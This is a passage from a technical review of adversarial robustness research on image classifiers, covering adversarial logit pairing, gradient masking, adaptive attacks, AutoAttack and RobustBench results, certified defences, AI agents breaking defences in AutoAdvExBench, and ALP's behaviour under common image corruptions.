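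ALP did better, and its pairing penalty raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 1.7 points on MNIST, 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet when the network trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images. When the network trained on attacked images only, the penalty changed accuracy by −2.3, −0.3 and +0.2 points. With 1,000 test images, a difference of two points could easily be chance, so only the gains on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet with mixed training stand out.

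Even these gains may not be real robustness. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether ALP had removed some perturbations or had distorted the loss so much that PGD could not find them. Summers and Dinneen accepted that ALP had failed on ImageNet, but pointed out that nobody had refuted its advantage on smaller datasets, and they still found one under attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

### Two re-evaluations of different recipes

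Accuracy was 0.6% in one paper and 13.5% or more in another, but the networks had different training losses. Mosbach and colleagues point out that the network Engstrom and colleagues attacked had trained on clean images with the pairing penalty. Its loss left out the cross-entropy on the attacked image, a term included in the version of ALP that Kannan and colleagues had mainly recommended. Without that term, the loss doesn't directly penalise the network for mislabelling an attacked image. It only rewards similarity between the logits for the clean and attacked images, which the network can partly achieve by making all its logits small.

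Mosbach and colleagues also found that this reduced recipe failed on Tiny ImageNet, with an accuracy of 0.8%. They then attacked a second network released by Kannan and colleagues, which was trained on full ImageNet and then fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet with the reduced recipe. Its accuracy was 72.0% on clean images, but under attack it fell to 31.8% with the default settings, 10.0% with 400 larger steps and 3.6% with restarts. The two papers therefore agree about the released models.

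On MNIST and CIFAR-10, however, the reduced recipe did as well as adversarial training or slightly better, so results on one dataset were a poor guide to results on the others.

Neither paper tested the InceptionV3 model that scored the headline 27.9%. The tested network with the most similar training was the Tiny ImageNet one trained on clean and attacked images with the pairing penalty. Its accuracy under the 10-step attack, 26.3%, happens to be close to the InceptionV3's, and the strongest attack cut it roughly in half. The unreleased InceptionV3 may have kept some robustness too, but its 10-step score is little evidence of how much. Pairing also added only 1.2 points under the 10-step attack on Tiny ImageNet, compared with the 24 points that Kannan and colleagues had reported on ImageNet.

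### Did the training objective cause the failure?

Engstrom and colleagues raised two objections to ALP's training objective. Both concern how it departs from the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, which minimises only the worst-case loss.

One objection is that ALP also minimises the loss on clean images. In the min-max problem, the network is trained only on attacked versions of those images. Adding a loss on the clean images changes the goal, because the network can then reduce its total loss by improving on clean images while doing worse on attacked ones.

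The other objection is that ALP trains on targeted attacks, which solve $\min_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta, y_{\mathrm{adv}})$ for a wrong class $y_{\mathrm{adv}}$ instead of $\max_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$. If a small change would make the network label a picture of a husky "malamute", an attack aimed at "teapot" may never produce that change, so the network may not learn to resist it. Kannan and colleagues had cited other researchers' advice to use targeted attacks on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this advice was about evaluating attacks, not about training a network or showing that a defence is secure.

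Mosbach and colleagues' Tiny ImageNet experiments test both objections, because they varied each choice. The table gives accuracy under their strongest attack with a random target, with clean accuracy in brackets. In the targeted attacks used for training, the target was the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

| Images in the classification loss | Trained on targeted attacks | Trained on untargeted attacks |
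|---|---|---|
| Clean, with pairing penalty | 0.3 (51.5) | 1.4 (53.3) |
| Clean and attacked | 9.4 (46.3) | 17.9 (54.7) |
| Clean and attacked, with pairing penalty | 13.5 (45.2) | 20.1 (37.4) |
| Attacked only | 16.3 (41.2) | 12.5 (19.6) |

(The paper gives both 0.3% and 0.8% for the top left recipe.)

Training against targeted attacks was a weakness when the network trained on both kinds of image. Switching to untargeted attacks raised accuracy from 9.4% to 17.9% without pairing and from 13.5% to 20.1% with it. But for the recipe that Engstrom and colleagues had broken, the same switch raised accuracy only from 0.3% to 1.4%, so targeted training cannot explain why that network had almost no robustness.

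The evidence on clean images is mixed. With targeted attacks, removing clean images from the loss raised accuracy from 9.4% to 16.3%, consistent with the objection. With untargeted attacks, removing them lowered accuracy from 17.9% to 12.5%, probably because the network had barely learned the task, since it classified only 19.6% of clean images correctly. Including clean images evidently still allows some robustness. Adding attacked images to the classification loss made a larger difference, raising accuracy from 0.3% to 13.5% with targeted attacks and from 1.4% to 20.1% with untargeted ones. The lack of attacked images in that loss best explains why the released models failed on these harder datasets, though the same recipe, also without them, succeeded on MNIST.

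The highest accuracy under attack in the table was 20.1%. Compared with the same training without pairing, that network gained 2.2 points under attack but lost 17.3 points on clean images.

### Feature denoising

In December 2018, Xie and colleagues reported much better results on ImageNet at the same 16/255 budget. They had noticed that a barely visible perturbation produces a lot of noise in a network's feature maps, the grids of intermediate values that its layers compute. They described ALP as a kind of denoising at the last stage, with the clean image's logits as the noise-free reference. Their own method removes noise earlier, inside the network.

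A denoising block replaces the value $v_i$ at each position of a feature map with a weighted average over all positions:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{C(v)}\sum_j w(v_i, v_j)\,v_j$$

In the best version, the weights $w$ depend on a learned measure of similarity between positions, and $C(v)$ makes them add up to 1. Averaging can erase useful detail, so the block passes the result through a small learned layer and adds the output to the original features. Xie and colleagues put four such blocks into a ResNet-152 and trained it only on attacked images, which they generated with 30 steps of targeted PGD.

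The network scored 55.7% under the 10-step protocol that Kannan and colleagues had used, compared with 27.9% for ALP. Its accuracy fell to 45.5% at 100 steps and 42.6% at 2,000, and Xie and colleagues saw little change between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The 10-step test therefore also overstated this network's accuracy, by at least 13 points, but the longer attack did not bring it close to zero.

Denoising accounts for only a small part of the advantage over ALP. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* reports that the same ResNet-152 without the denoising blocks scored 52.5% at 10 steps and 39.2% at 2,000, so the blocks added just over three points. A ResNet-101 without them scored 49.7% at 10 steps, compared with 30.2% for the ResNet-101 that Kannan and colleagues had trained with ALP. Adversarial training without pairing could therefore work on ImageNet, although Kannan and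 colleagues' version had reached only 3.9%. Xie and colleagues cautioned that the systems they compared differed in more than the defence. For instance, Xie and colleagues used batches of 4,096 images instead of 1,600, and included no clean images.

These results also bear on the objections of Engstrom and colleagues, because Xie and colleagues' network withstood 2,000 steps of targeted PGD on ImageNet even though it was trained on targeted attacks. Xie and colleagues did not report results for untargeted attacks, so the network may still be vulnerable to them.

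"Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness" also reports an independently designed test, a 2018 competition. An entry based on the paper's method faced 48 attacks from other teams, unknown in advance, at a perturbation budget of 32/255. An image counted as correct only if the network classified all 48 attacked versions correctly. The entry scored 50.6%, and the runner-up 40.8%. These were black-box attacks, so the result is weaker evidence about the worst case than the 2,000-step test.

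The gain in robustness came with lower accuracy on clean images. The ResNet-152 with denoising blocks classified 65.3% of them correctly after adversarial training, compared with 79.1% after ordinary training. Kannan and colleagues had reported 72% for ALP.

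## Why defences against adversarial perturbations keep being bypassed

ALP was one of many defences that looked strong until somebody tried a better attack. This keeps happening partly because, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner pointed out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a defence's designer has to show that no attack can work, while an attacker needs to find only one that does.

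Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 400 of 1,000 test images. Its accuracy under attack is then 60%, which is an upper bound on its robustness. A second attack that fools it on 300 images, including 150 that the first attack missed, lowers the bound to 45%. Further attacks can lower the bound but never raise it. Slowing down the search for adversarial perturbations doesn't help the defender much. Athalye and colleagues regard two classifiers as equally robust even if fooling one takes a second per image and fooling the other takes ten.

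Gradient masking, as in ALP, can make the bound misleadingly high. Athalye and colleagues call masking "obfuscated gradients" when it follows directly from a defence's design, whereas ALP's bumpy loss surface resulted from training.

### Three forms of gradient masking

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, often because the defence includes a step that has no useful derivative. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But 108 becomes 112, so a change of 8 levels can still alter the network's input. To get around such steps, Athalye and colleagues kept them when running the classifier but replaced them with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

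Defences that use randomness, for instance by resizing each image by a random amount, produce stochastic gradients. Suppose the slope of the loss with respect to a pixel value is +1 on average, but any single run gives either +6 or −4 with equal probability. An attacker who uses one run moves in the wrong direction half the time, but the average of 100 runs has the correct sign about 97% of the time.

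Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, such as defences that repeatedly adjust an image to "clean" it before classification. For example, a loop might move a pixel value halfway towards 0 or 100, whichever is nearer, and repeat this 20 times. A starting value of 48 ends up almost exactly at 0, and 52 almost exactly at 100. A change of 4 reverses the outcome, but the gradient at either starting value is only about one millionth. If each repetition doubled small differences instead of halving them, the gradient would be about a million. The attacker can avoid the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

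### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness to white-box attacks without proving it. Seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues' new attacks overcame six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker. The table gives percentage accuracy for four of the defences.

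| Defence | What it does | Masking | Dataset | Reported | After new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0 |
| Input transformations | Compresses the image or rebuilds it from clean patches, among other methods | Shattered, partly stochastic | ImageNet | over 60 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | ImageNet | 32.8 | 0 |
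| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards one that a generative model finds more probable | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 |

Defense-GAN was the one defence that was only partly bypassed, keeping 55% accuracy on MNIST. Some of the original tests had been weak. One randomised defence had been tested with only a single gradient step, and a stronger attack on random resizing had been dismissed as computationally impossible.

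The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other defence, cascade adversarial training, also encouraged similar logits for clean and attacked images, as ALP does. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its reported accuracy, but that accuracy was only about 15% at half the usual perturbation budget, compared with over 70% for Mądry and colleagues' method at the same budget.

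Combining a masking defence with adversarial training could leave a network less robust than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but the new attack cut this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved by itself. The network had trained against an attack that worked poorly on the encoding, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

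### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed after a defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works. Hardly any designers tested their defences against adaptive attacks in 2017. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020, after guidelines such as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) appeared.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed all thirteen of the defences they selected from leading conferences, even though almost all had faced adaptive attacks in their original evaluations. The new attacks reduced most of the defences to the accuracy of an undefended or otherwise ordinary baseline. The team contacted the designers of every defence, and all who replied acknowledged that the attacks worked.

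Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, so the result does not mean that every published defence fails. However, they chose them before they knew the outcomes and reported every case.

The original tests had several flaws. Designers often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others left a component out of the attack or ran it for too few steps. In some cases, a gradient-free attack would have worked better than a gradient-based one.

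A less obvious fault was using an attack objective that did not match success. Suppose a defence combines a classifier with a detector, and an attack must fool both. The attack's designer might score each perturbation by adding a classifier score and a detector score, each positive if that component was fooled. A perturbation that scores 10 on the classifier and −2 on the detector has a total of 8, but the detector catches it. One that scores 1 on each has a total of only 2, but succeeds. Even a perfect search for the highest total would therefore choose the first perturbation, which fails.

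For each of the thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues found a simpler attack than those in the original paper. They needed no new techniques, and concluded that researchers had applied the existing ones poorly. But no single attack would have defeated all thirteen, so they also concluded that adaptive evaluation cannot be automated.

One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, is designed to mask gradients. Each layer keeps its $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a slight change in the image can change which values are kept and make the output jump. An adversarially trained network with this design had only 0.16% accuracy under the adaptive attack. Adversarial training alone gives far higher accuracy under attack, so here too the extra defence had weakened the attack used in training.

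### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest an attack is not working properly:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- The attack sometimes fails with an unlimited budget, when it could simply replace the image with a picture of something else.
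- Random sampling finds harmful perturbations that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed the second sign in its original paper, where a black-box attack reduced accuracy to 67% but the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

These signs can reveal an inadequate test, but a test without them may still be inadequate. For example, ALP's published ImageNet results did not show the second sign, even though the attacks used were short. *Auto-ART* (2026) automatically checks for signs of masking before a robustness test, including a large gap between white-box and black-box results. Automation makes checks harder to forget, but it cannot cover every new way for an attack to fail.

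### AutoAttack

Another response was to test every defence with the same strong attacks. AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and use different losses. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box search that uses no gradients, so it can succeed where gradient masking makes the others fail.

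All the attack settings are fixed, so a designer can't make a defence look better by choosing too few steps or a poor step size. This rule would have ruled out many of the weak tests described above. Using several different attacks also helps when no single attack fails badly, because different attacks often fool a network on different images.

But a fixed test can miss the same weakness every time. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes how AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of defences that add "dummy" classes to the classifier. A standard attack tries to make any wrong class score higher than the correct one, and the dummy class is the easiest to raise. The attack then stops, although ending up in the dummy class does the defender no harm. Running it for more steps would not help much, because it has the wrong objective.

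### What the leaderboard shows

Researchers created RobustBench, the leaderboard that Bunzel used, because thousands of papers had appeared on adversarial robustness and it was unclear which methods worked. For each network, it lists the AutoAttack score and the lowest accuracy anyone has found, including results from adaptive attacks. To keep the standard test reliable, RobustBench excludes classifiers that use randomness or run an optimisation loop on each image.

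The maintainers argue that, with such restrictions, a standard test can usually estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues were much less optimistic. RobustBench's April 2026 CIFAR-10 ranking, at the 8/255 budget, gives some support to both views. It listed 98 defended networks, and for 93 of them the AutoAttack score was within 0.13 percentage points of the lowest known accuracy. The other five all added something to an ordinary network, such as an unusual layer or a second classifier. The accuracy of one fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when it was attacked with perturbations computed on the network it was built from.

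The agreement for the other 93 networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network's lowest known accuracy is by default its AutoAttack score if nobody has published a stronger attack on it.

Two of the exceptions used MeanSparse, an operation that suppresses small variations in the internal features of a trained network. The table shows accuracy with and without it for these two and for a third case from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking.

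| Dataset and network | Without MeanSparse, lowest known | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

In all three cases, AutoAttack showed a gain of one to two points, but an adaptive attack showed a small loss. The adaptive attack used the smooth approximation that Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018. The first of these networks is the most robust in Bunzel's comparison, at 75.28%, but that figure is therefore too high. The network drops to second place when RobustBench ranks by lowest known accuracy.

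The same network without MeanSparse ranks first, at 73.71%. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. Four networks at the bottom of the ranking have clean accuracy of about 89% to 94% but accuracy under attack of 1.35% or less. Two of them come from papers at major conferences.

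A high rank does not show that a network is robust at other perturbation budgets or to other kinds of change. Defences also reduce accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared the CIFAR-10 networks at this budget with undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture, and found that the defended ones were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average.

### Certified guarantees

A certified defence proves that no allowed perturbation can change the prediction, instead of searching for one that does. One approach calculates how far each logit could move under any allowed perturbation. If the correct class's logit always stays above 2.0 and no other logit can exceed 1.5, the prediction cannot change. If the calculation shows that another logit might reach 2.5, the result is inconclusive, because the network may still be safe if the estimated ranges are too wide.

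Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on adversarial robustness, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. One network on RobustBench has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, so a better attack could lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, about half the share for the leading networks.

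Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, provides a guarantee that holds with high probability and works with larger networks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the guaranteed budgets are typically smaller than perturbations people fail to notice, and that the method requires a lot of computation. Any certificate also covers only the norm and budget in its proof, so a certified network may still fail if the attacker rotates the image.

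### Why adversarial training has lasted

Years of stronger attacks have barely lowered the 45.8% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10 in 2017. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% in 2018, and RobustBench lists 44.04%, though the networks and tests differ slightly. Over the same period, later versions of adversarial training raised the best accuracy by almost 30 points.

One likely reason adversarial training has held up better than many other defences is that it changes the network's parameters without adding rounding, random resizing or a cleaning loop, which would interfere with the gradient when the classifier is in use. Training also uses a search for adversarial perturbations much like the one used in testing.

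This does not rule out masking, and the combined defences above failed because their training attacks were too weak. Mądry and colleagues used a stronger attack and, as Athalye and colleagues noted, also performed all the checks for masking. Adversarial training still has no proof of robustness, scales poorly to large models, and protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training.

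### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that seemed to avoid some of these drawbacks. The defence makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds noise to them, and feeds them to the network together. It then combines predictions from several of the network's layers using a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one layer or extreme score. The paper reported accuracy under attack of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training.

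When the attack started from a blank image and targeted the class "cat", it produced an image with cat-like features. Robust networks often behave this way, so the result also suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the published code and tested it at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was similar to the originally published results, but its accuracy under adaptive attacks was much lower.

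| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Perturbations computed with a simple average in place of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, averaged over the defence's randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Best combination of attacks | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Both the randomness and CrossMax had masked the gradients. The test used only 100 images, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. The result also shows that recognisable, cat-like perturbations are poor evidence of robustness.

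Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the original evaluation could have detected the problem. They used a method by Zimmermann and colleagues that modifies the classifier's last layer so that every test image is certain to have a harmful perturbation nearby. An adequate attack should find one for every image, but the original attack did so for only 60%. Unlike most warning signs, this check tests the attack on a problem with a known answer.

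Attackers make mistakes too. Fort found a bug in the first version of the re-evaluation that allowed perturbations up to ten times too large, but the corrected version still broke the defence. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

### Can AI systems do the testing?

If most evaluations fail because researchers don't apply known techniques carefully enough, AI agents might be able to do some of the evaluating. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this, *AutoAdvExBench*, from 51 implementations of published defences, and added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course for comparison. They also counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective.

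An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half its original value. In the March 2025 preprint, the best agent on the 51 published defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got 31 defences to run in the required form, obtained a usable gradient calculation for 22, got a one-step attack to work on 13, and succeeded on 11.

Most of the failures therefore occurred before the attack. No model succeeded on any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow software library. Gradient masking was also an obstacle. When a gradient existed but did not point in a useful direction, the agent never found the right remedy.

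In the conference version, a few months later, Carlini and colleagues reported that a combination of agents broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the course exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the published defences. These models are well over a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The models could also have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, although giving an agent the attack paper did not help it much in the early tests.

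If an agent breaks a defence, anyone can confirm it by checking the attacked images. A failed attack by an agent, like one by a human, doesn't prove the defence is robust, because a better attack may still exist. Agents could make adaptive testing easy enough to do routinely, but the tests would still give only an upper bound on robustness.

### Harder problems, and new defences of an old kind

In *Position* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that progress has been slow even on the "toy" problem of small image perturbations, and that evaluation is getting harder as the field turns to language models. An image classifier's answer is right or wrong, a norm limits how much the attacker may change the image, and gradients make the search for attacks efficient. With a language model, researchers often have to judge whether an answer is harmful, the attacker may write almost anything, and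 people still find better attacks than automated searches do.

Rando and colleagues reasonably describe the image problem as largely unsolved, since the best CIFAR-10 network still misclassifies more than a quarter of images at a small perturbation budget. But the rise in accuracy under attack from 44% to almost 74% is real progress, and researchers could measure it because the problem is so narrowly defined. Rando and colleagues recommend such well-defined problems for scientific work, even if these problems leave out much of what a real attacker could do.

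Researchers continue to propose defences that misdirect the attacker's search. Several recent ones target black-box attackers, who submit many slightly different images and watch how the scores change. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) found that the leading defence of this type was vulnerable to adaptive attacks, and proposed a replacement that makes the scores jump in ways that disrupt the search. In October, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposed shifting the scores in a consistent direction, so that an attacker cannot remove the distortion by averaging. It held up against two adaptive attacks, and the result counted was that of the more successful attack.

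Hiding information makes more sense here than in the white-box setting, because the attacker lacks access to the network. But it does not remove the harmful perturbations, and it gives no protection if the network leaks or if perturbations computed on another network transfer to it. The evidence for both new defences also comes from adaptive tests run by their own designers, as it did for almost all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues bypassed.

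## What adversarial logit pairing does under noise, blur and weather

When Hendrycks and Dietterich tested ALP, they knew it had failed as a defence but did not consider this a decisive reason to dismiss it. They found that ALP made a network's predictions much steadier under image changes that were not designed to fool it. Two other groups measured the accuracy of ALP networks on corrupted images and got much less favourable results.

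### Fewer changed predictions on Tiny ImageNet-P

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a publicly available ResNet-50 for Tiny ImageNet, fine-tuned with ALP. On Tiny ImageNet-P, its mean flip probability was 41% lower than the comparison network's, and its mean top-5 distance was 40% lower. These decreases are relative, so if the comparison network changed its prediction in 10% of frame comparisons, the ALP network would do so in 5.9%. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that ALP helped with all sorts of noise, blur, weather and digital perturbations, but they did not give separate figures for these types or report the network's accuracy.

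ALP tends to shrink a network's logits, but shrinking alone can't explain this result. Both scores depend only on the order of the logits, and halving every logit leaves that order unchanged.

Training on attacked images may matter more than pairing the outputs. Stability training, an older method, also teaches the network to give an altered copy of an image the same probabilities as the original, but it alters the copy with random noise instead of an attack. When Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 this way, its mean flip rate on ImageNet-P fell only from 58% to 57%.

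However, some of ALP's apparent gain may come from pre-training. Hendrycks and Dietterich did not name their comparison network. Their ALP network was probably the one that Kannan and colleagues released and Mosbach and colleagues attacked, which was pre-trained on full ImageNet. Its clean accuracy was 72.0%. Networks that Mosbach and colleagues trained from scratch on Tiny ImageNet scored 53.0% with ordinary training and 53.5% with the same pairing recipe, so the extra accuracy evidently came from pre-training, not pairing.

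More accurate networks also tend to change their predictions less when images are perturbed. On ImageNet-P, ResNet-50's mean flip rate is 42% lower than AlexNet's, and its clean accuracy is 19.6 percentage points higher. If Hendrycks and Dietterich compared a pre-trained ALP network with an ordinary one trained from scratch, a similar gap in accuracy could account for much of the 41% fall in flip rate. It would account less well for the fall in top-5 distance, because ResNet-50's is only 22% lower than AlexNet's. This explanation would not apply if both networks had the same pre-training.

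Either way, the steadiness did not require much adversarial robustness. If this was the network that Mosbach and colleagues attacked, their strongest attack had cut its accuracy to 3.6%.

### A steady prediction can be wrong

A classifier that labels every image "teapot" would be right 0.5% of the time on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, but it would beat the ALP network on both measures, with a relative decrease of 100%.

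Flip probability also treats all changes alike. If a picture shows a toucan, a change from "toucan" to "pelican" counts the same as a change from "pelican" to "toucan", although the second corrects an error.

The two quantities do constrain each other. Let $a$ be a classifier's accuracy on clean images and $p$ the share of images whose prediction changes when they are perturbed. Accuracy can change only on those images, so

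$$a - p \;\le\; \text{accuracy on perturbed images} \;\le\; a + p$$

Suppose one classifier has a clean accuracy of 90% and changes its prediction on 12% of images when they are perturbed, while another has a clean accuracy of 70% and changes its prediction on 5%. The first is right on at least 78% of perturbed images and the second on at most 75%, so the classifier that changes its predictions more often is still more accurate. These bounds apply directly to the noise sequences in ImageNet-P, where each frame is compared with the clean image. The other sequences compare neighbouring frames, and small changes between them can add up.

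Hendrycks and Dietterich reported a gain in stability on Tiny ImageNet-P. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, described this as a gain in robustness to common corruptions on Tiny ImageNet-C, which measures accuracy. The mistake matters because they were reviewing the evidence on whether adversarial training helps with common corruptions, and they counted this result as evidence that it does.

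### Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C

The most detailed accuracy test is in an appendix to *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2020), in which Sun, Wang and colleagues proposed adapting a network to each test image before classifying it. They chose ALP as a strong method for comparison because they understood Hendrycks and Dietterich to have found it the most effective training method on the corruption benchmark.

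They trained a 26-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with ALP, using the procedure and settings Kannan and colleagues recommended, and compared it with an ordinarily trained ResNet-26. They did not try ALP on ImageNet, explaining that neither of the earlier papers had done so, but Kannan and colleagues' paper was mainly about ImageNet.

ALP nearly doubled the error on clean images, from 8.9% to 16.5%. The table gives the percentage of images that each network misclassified at severity 5, the highest. The "rise" is the increase over the same network's clean error. The rises and means are calculated from the published error rates.

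| Test images | Ordinary, error | ALP, error | Ordinary, rise | ALP, rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8.9 | 16.5 | – | – |
| Gaussian noise | 50.5 | 22.7 | 41.6 | 6.2 |
| Shot noise | 47.2 | 22.9 | 38.3 | 6.4 |
| Impulse noise | 56.1 | 28.3 | 47.2 | 11.8 |
| Defocus blur | 23.7 | 25.0 | 14.8 | 8.5 |
| Frosted glass blur | 51.7 | 25.6 | 42.8 | 9.1 |
| Motion blur | 24.3 | 27.4 | 15.4 | 10.9 |
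| Zoom blur | 26.3 | 23.1 | 17.4 | 6.6 |
| Snow | 25.6 | 25.2 | 16.7 | 8.7 |
| Frost | 34.4 | 27.2 | 25.5 | 10.7 |
| Fog | 28.1 | 64.8 | 19.2 | 48.3 |
| Brightness | 13.5 | 21.7 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Contrast | 25.0 | 73.6 | 16.1 | 57.1 |
| Elastic distortion | 27.4 | 23.0 | 18.5 | 6.5 |
| Pixelation | 55.8 | 20.2 | 46.9 | 3.7 |
| JPEG compression | 29.8 | 18.9 | 20.9 | 2.4 |
| Mean of all 15 | 34.6 | 30.0 | 25.7 | 13.5 |
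| Mean without fog and contrast | 35.9 | 23.9 | 27.0 | 7.4 |

Compared with ordinary training, ALP more than halved the error on Gaussian noise, shot noise, frosted glass blur and pixelation. It did slightly worse on defocus and motion blur, more than doubled the error on fog and almost tripled it on contrast. The overall mean therefore obscures the difference between the large increases in error on fog and contrast and the average improvement of 12 points on the other 13 corruptions.

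ALP's advantage disappears when the corruptions are milder. The next table gives mean errors at four of the five severities.

| Severity | Ordinary, all 15 | ALP, all 15 | Ordinary, without fog and contrast | ALP, without fog and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 | 17.9 | 16.5 | 17.9 |
| 2 | 18.8 | 19.7 | 20.2 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 22.4 | 22.2 | 24.1 | 20.2 |
| 5 | 34.6 | 30.0 | 35.9 | 23.9 |

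Sun and colleagues wrote that ALP significantly hurts performance at severities 1 to 3. This is true of many individual corruptions, but by severity 3 the ALP network and the ordinary network have practically the same mean error. On fog and contrast, ALP is already much worse at severity 2, with errors of 22.4% and 29.2%, while the ordinary network's error is 10% or less on both.

ALP looks much better when each network's error on corrupted images is compared with its own error on clean images. At severity 5, error rises by an average of 13.5 points with ALP and 25.7 with ordinary training, and ALP has the smaller rise on 12 of the 15 corruptions. At severity 2, ALP makes more errors overall, but its error rises by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 9.9 for ordinary training.

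This comparison fits the stability result, since ALP's performance changes less when the image changes. It also has the same weakness, since the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer would not rise. Someone choosing a network would care about total errors. If some images are clean and the rest have a random corruption at severity 5, the ALP network makes fewer errors only when more than about 62% of the images are corrupted.

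A network can roughly match ALP on corrupted images and still have a lower clean error. Before classifying each test image, Sun and colleagues' own method updates the network on a small extra task, recognising how far a copy of the image has been turned. Its mean error at severity 5 was 31.0%, close to ALP's, but its clean error was 7.9%. A version that kept its updates from one image to the next had a mean error of 20.4% at severity 5 and a clean error of 8.2%. However, both versions have an advantage over ALP because they can adapt to the corrupted images during the test.

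### A less favourable result on CIFAR-100-C

Chun, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, tested ALP on CIFAR-100 with a much deeper network, PyramidNet-200. They trained it on a mix of clean images and images attacked with one-step FGSM at a budget of 8/255, then tested it under the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at all five severities.

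Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) raised the error on clean images from 16.5% to 24.8% and the mean error on corrupted images from 45.1% to 50.0%. Corruption increased error slightly less with ALP, by 25.3 percentage points compared with 28.7 without it.

Chun and colleagues reported the errors by group. The table compares them with group averages calculated from Sun and colleagues' results at severity 5.

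| Corruption group | CIFAR-10-C, ordinary | CIFAR-10-C, ALP | CIFAR-100-C, ordinary | CIFAR-100-C, ALP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 51.3 | 24.6 | 74.6 | 69.9 |
| Blur | 31.5 | 25.3 | 46.8 | 51.8 |
| Digital | 34.5 | 33.9 | 38.7 | 44.7 |
| Weather | 25.4 | 34.7 | 30.7 | 40.6 |

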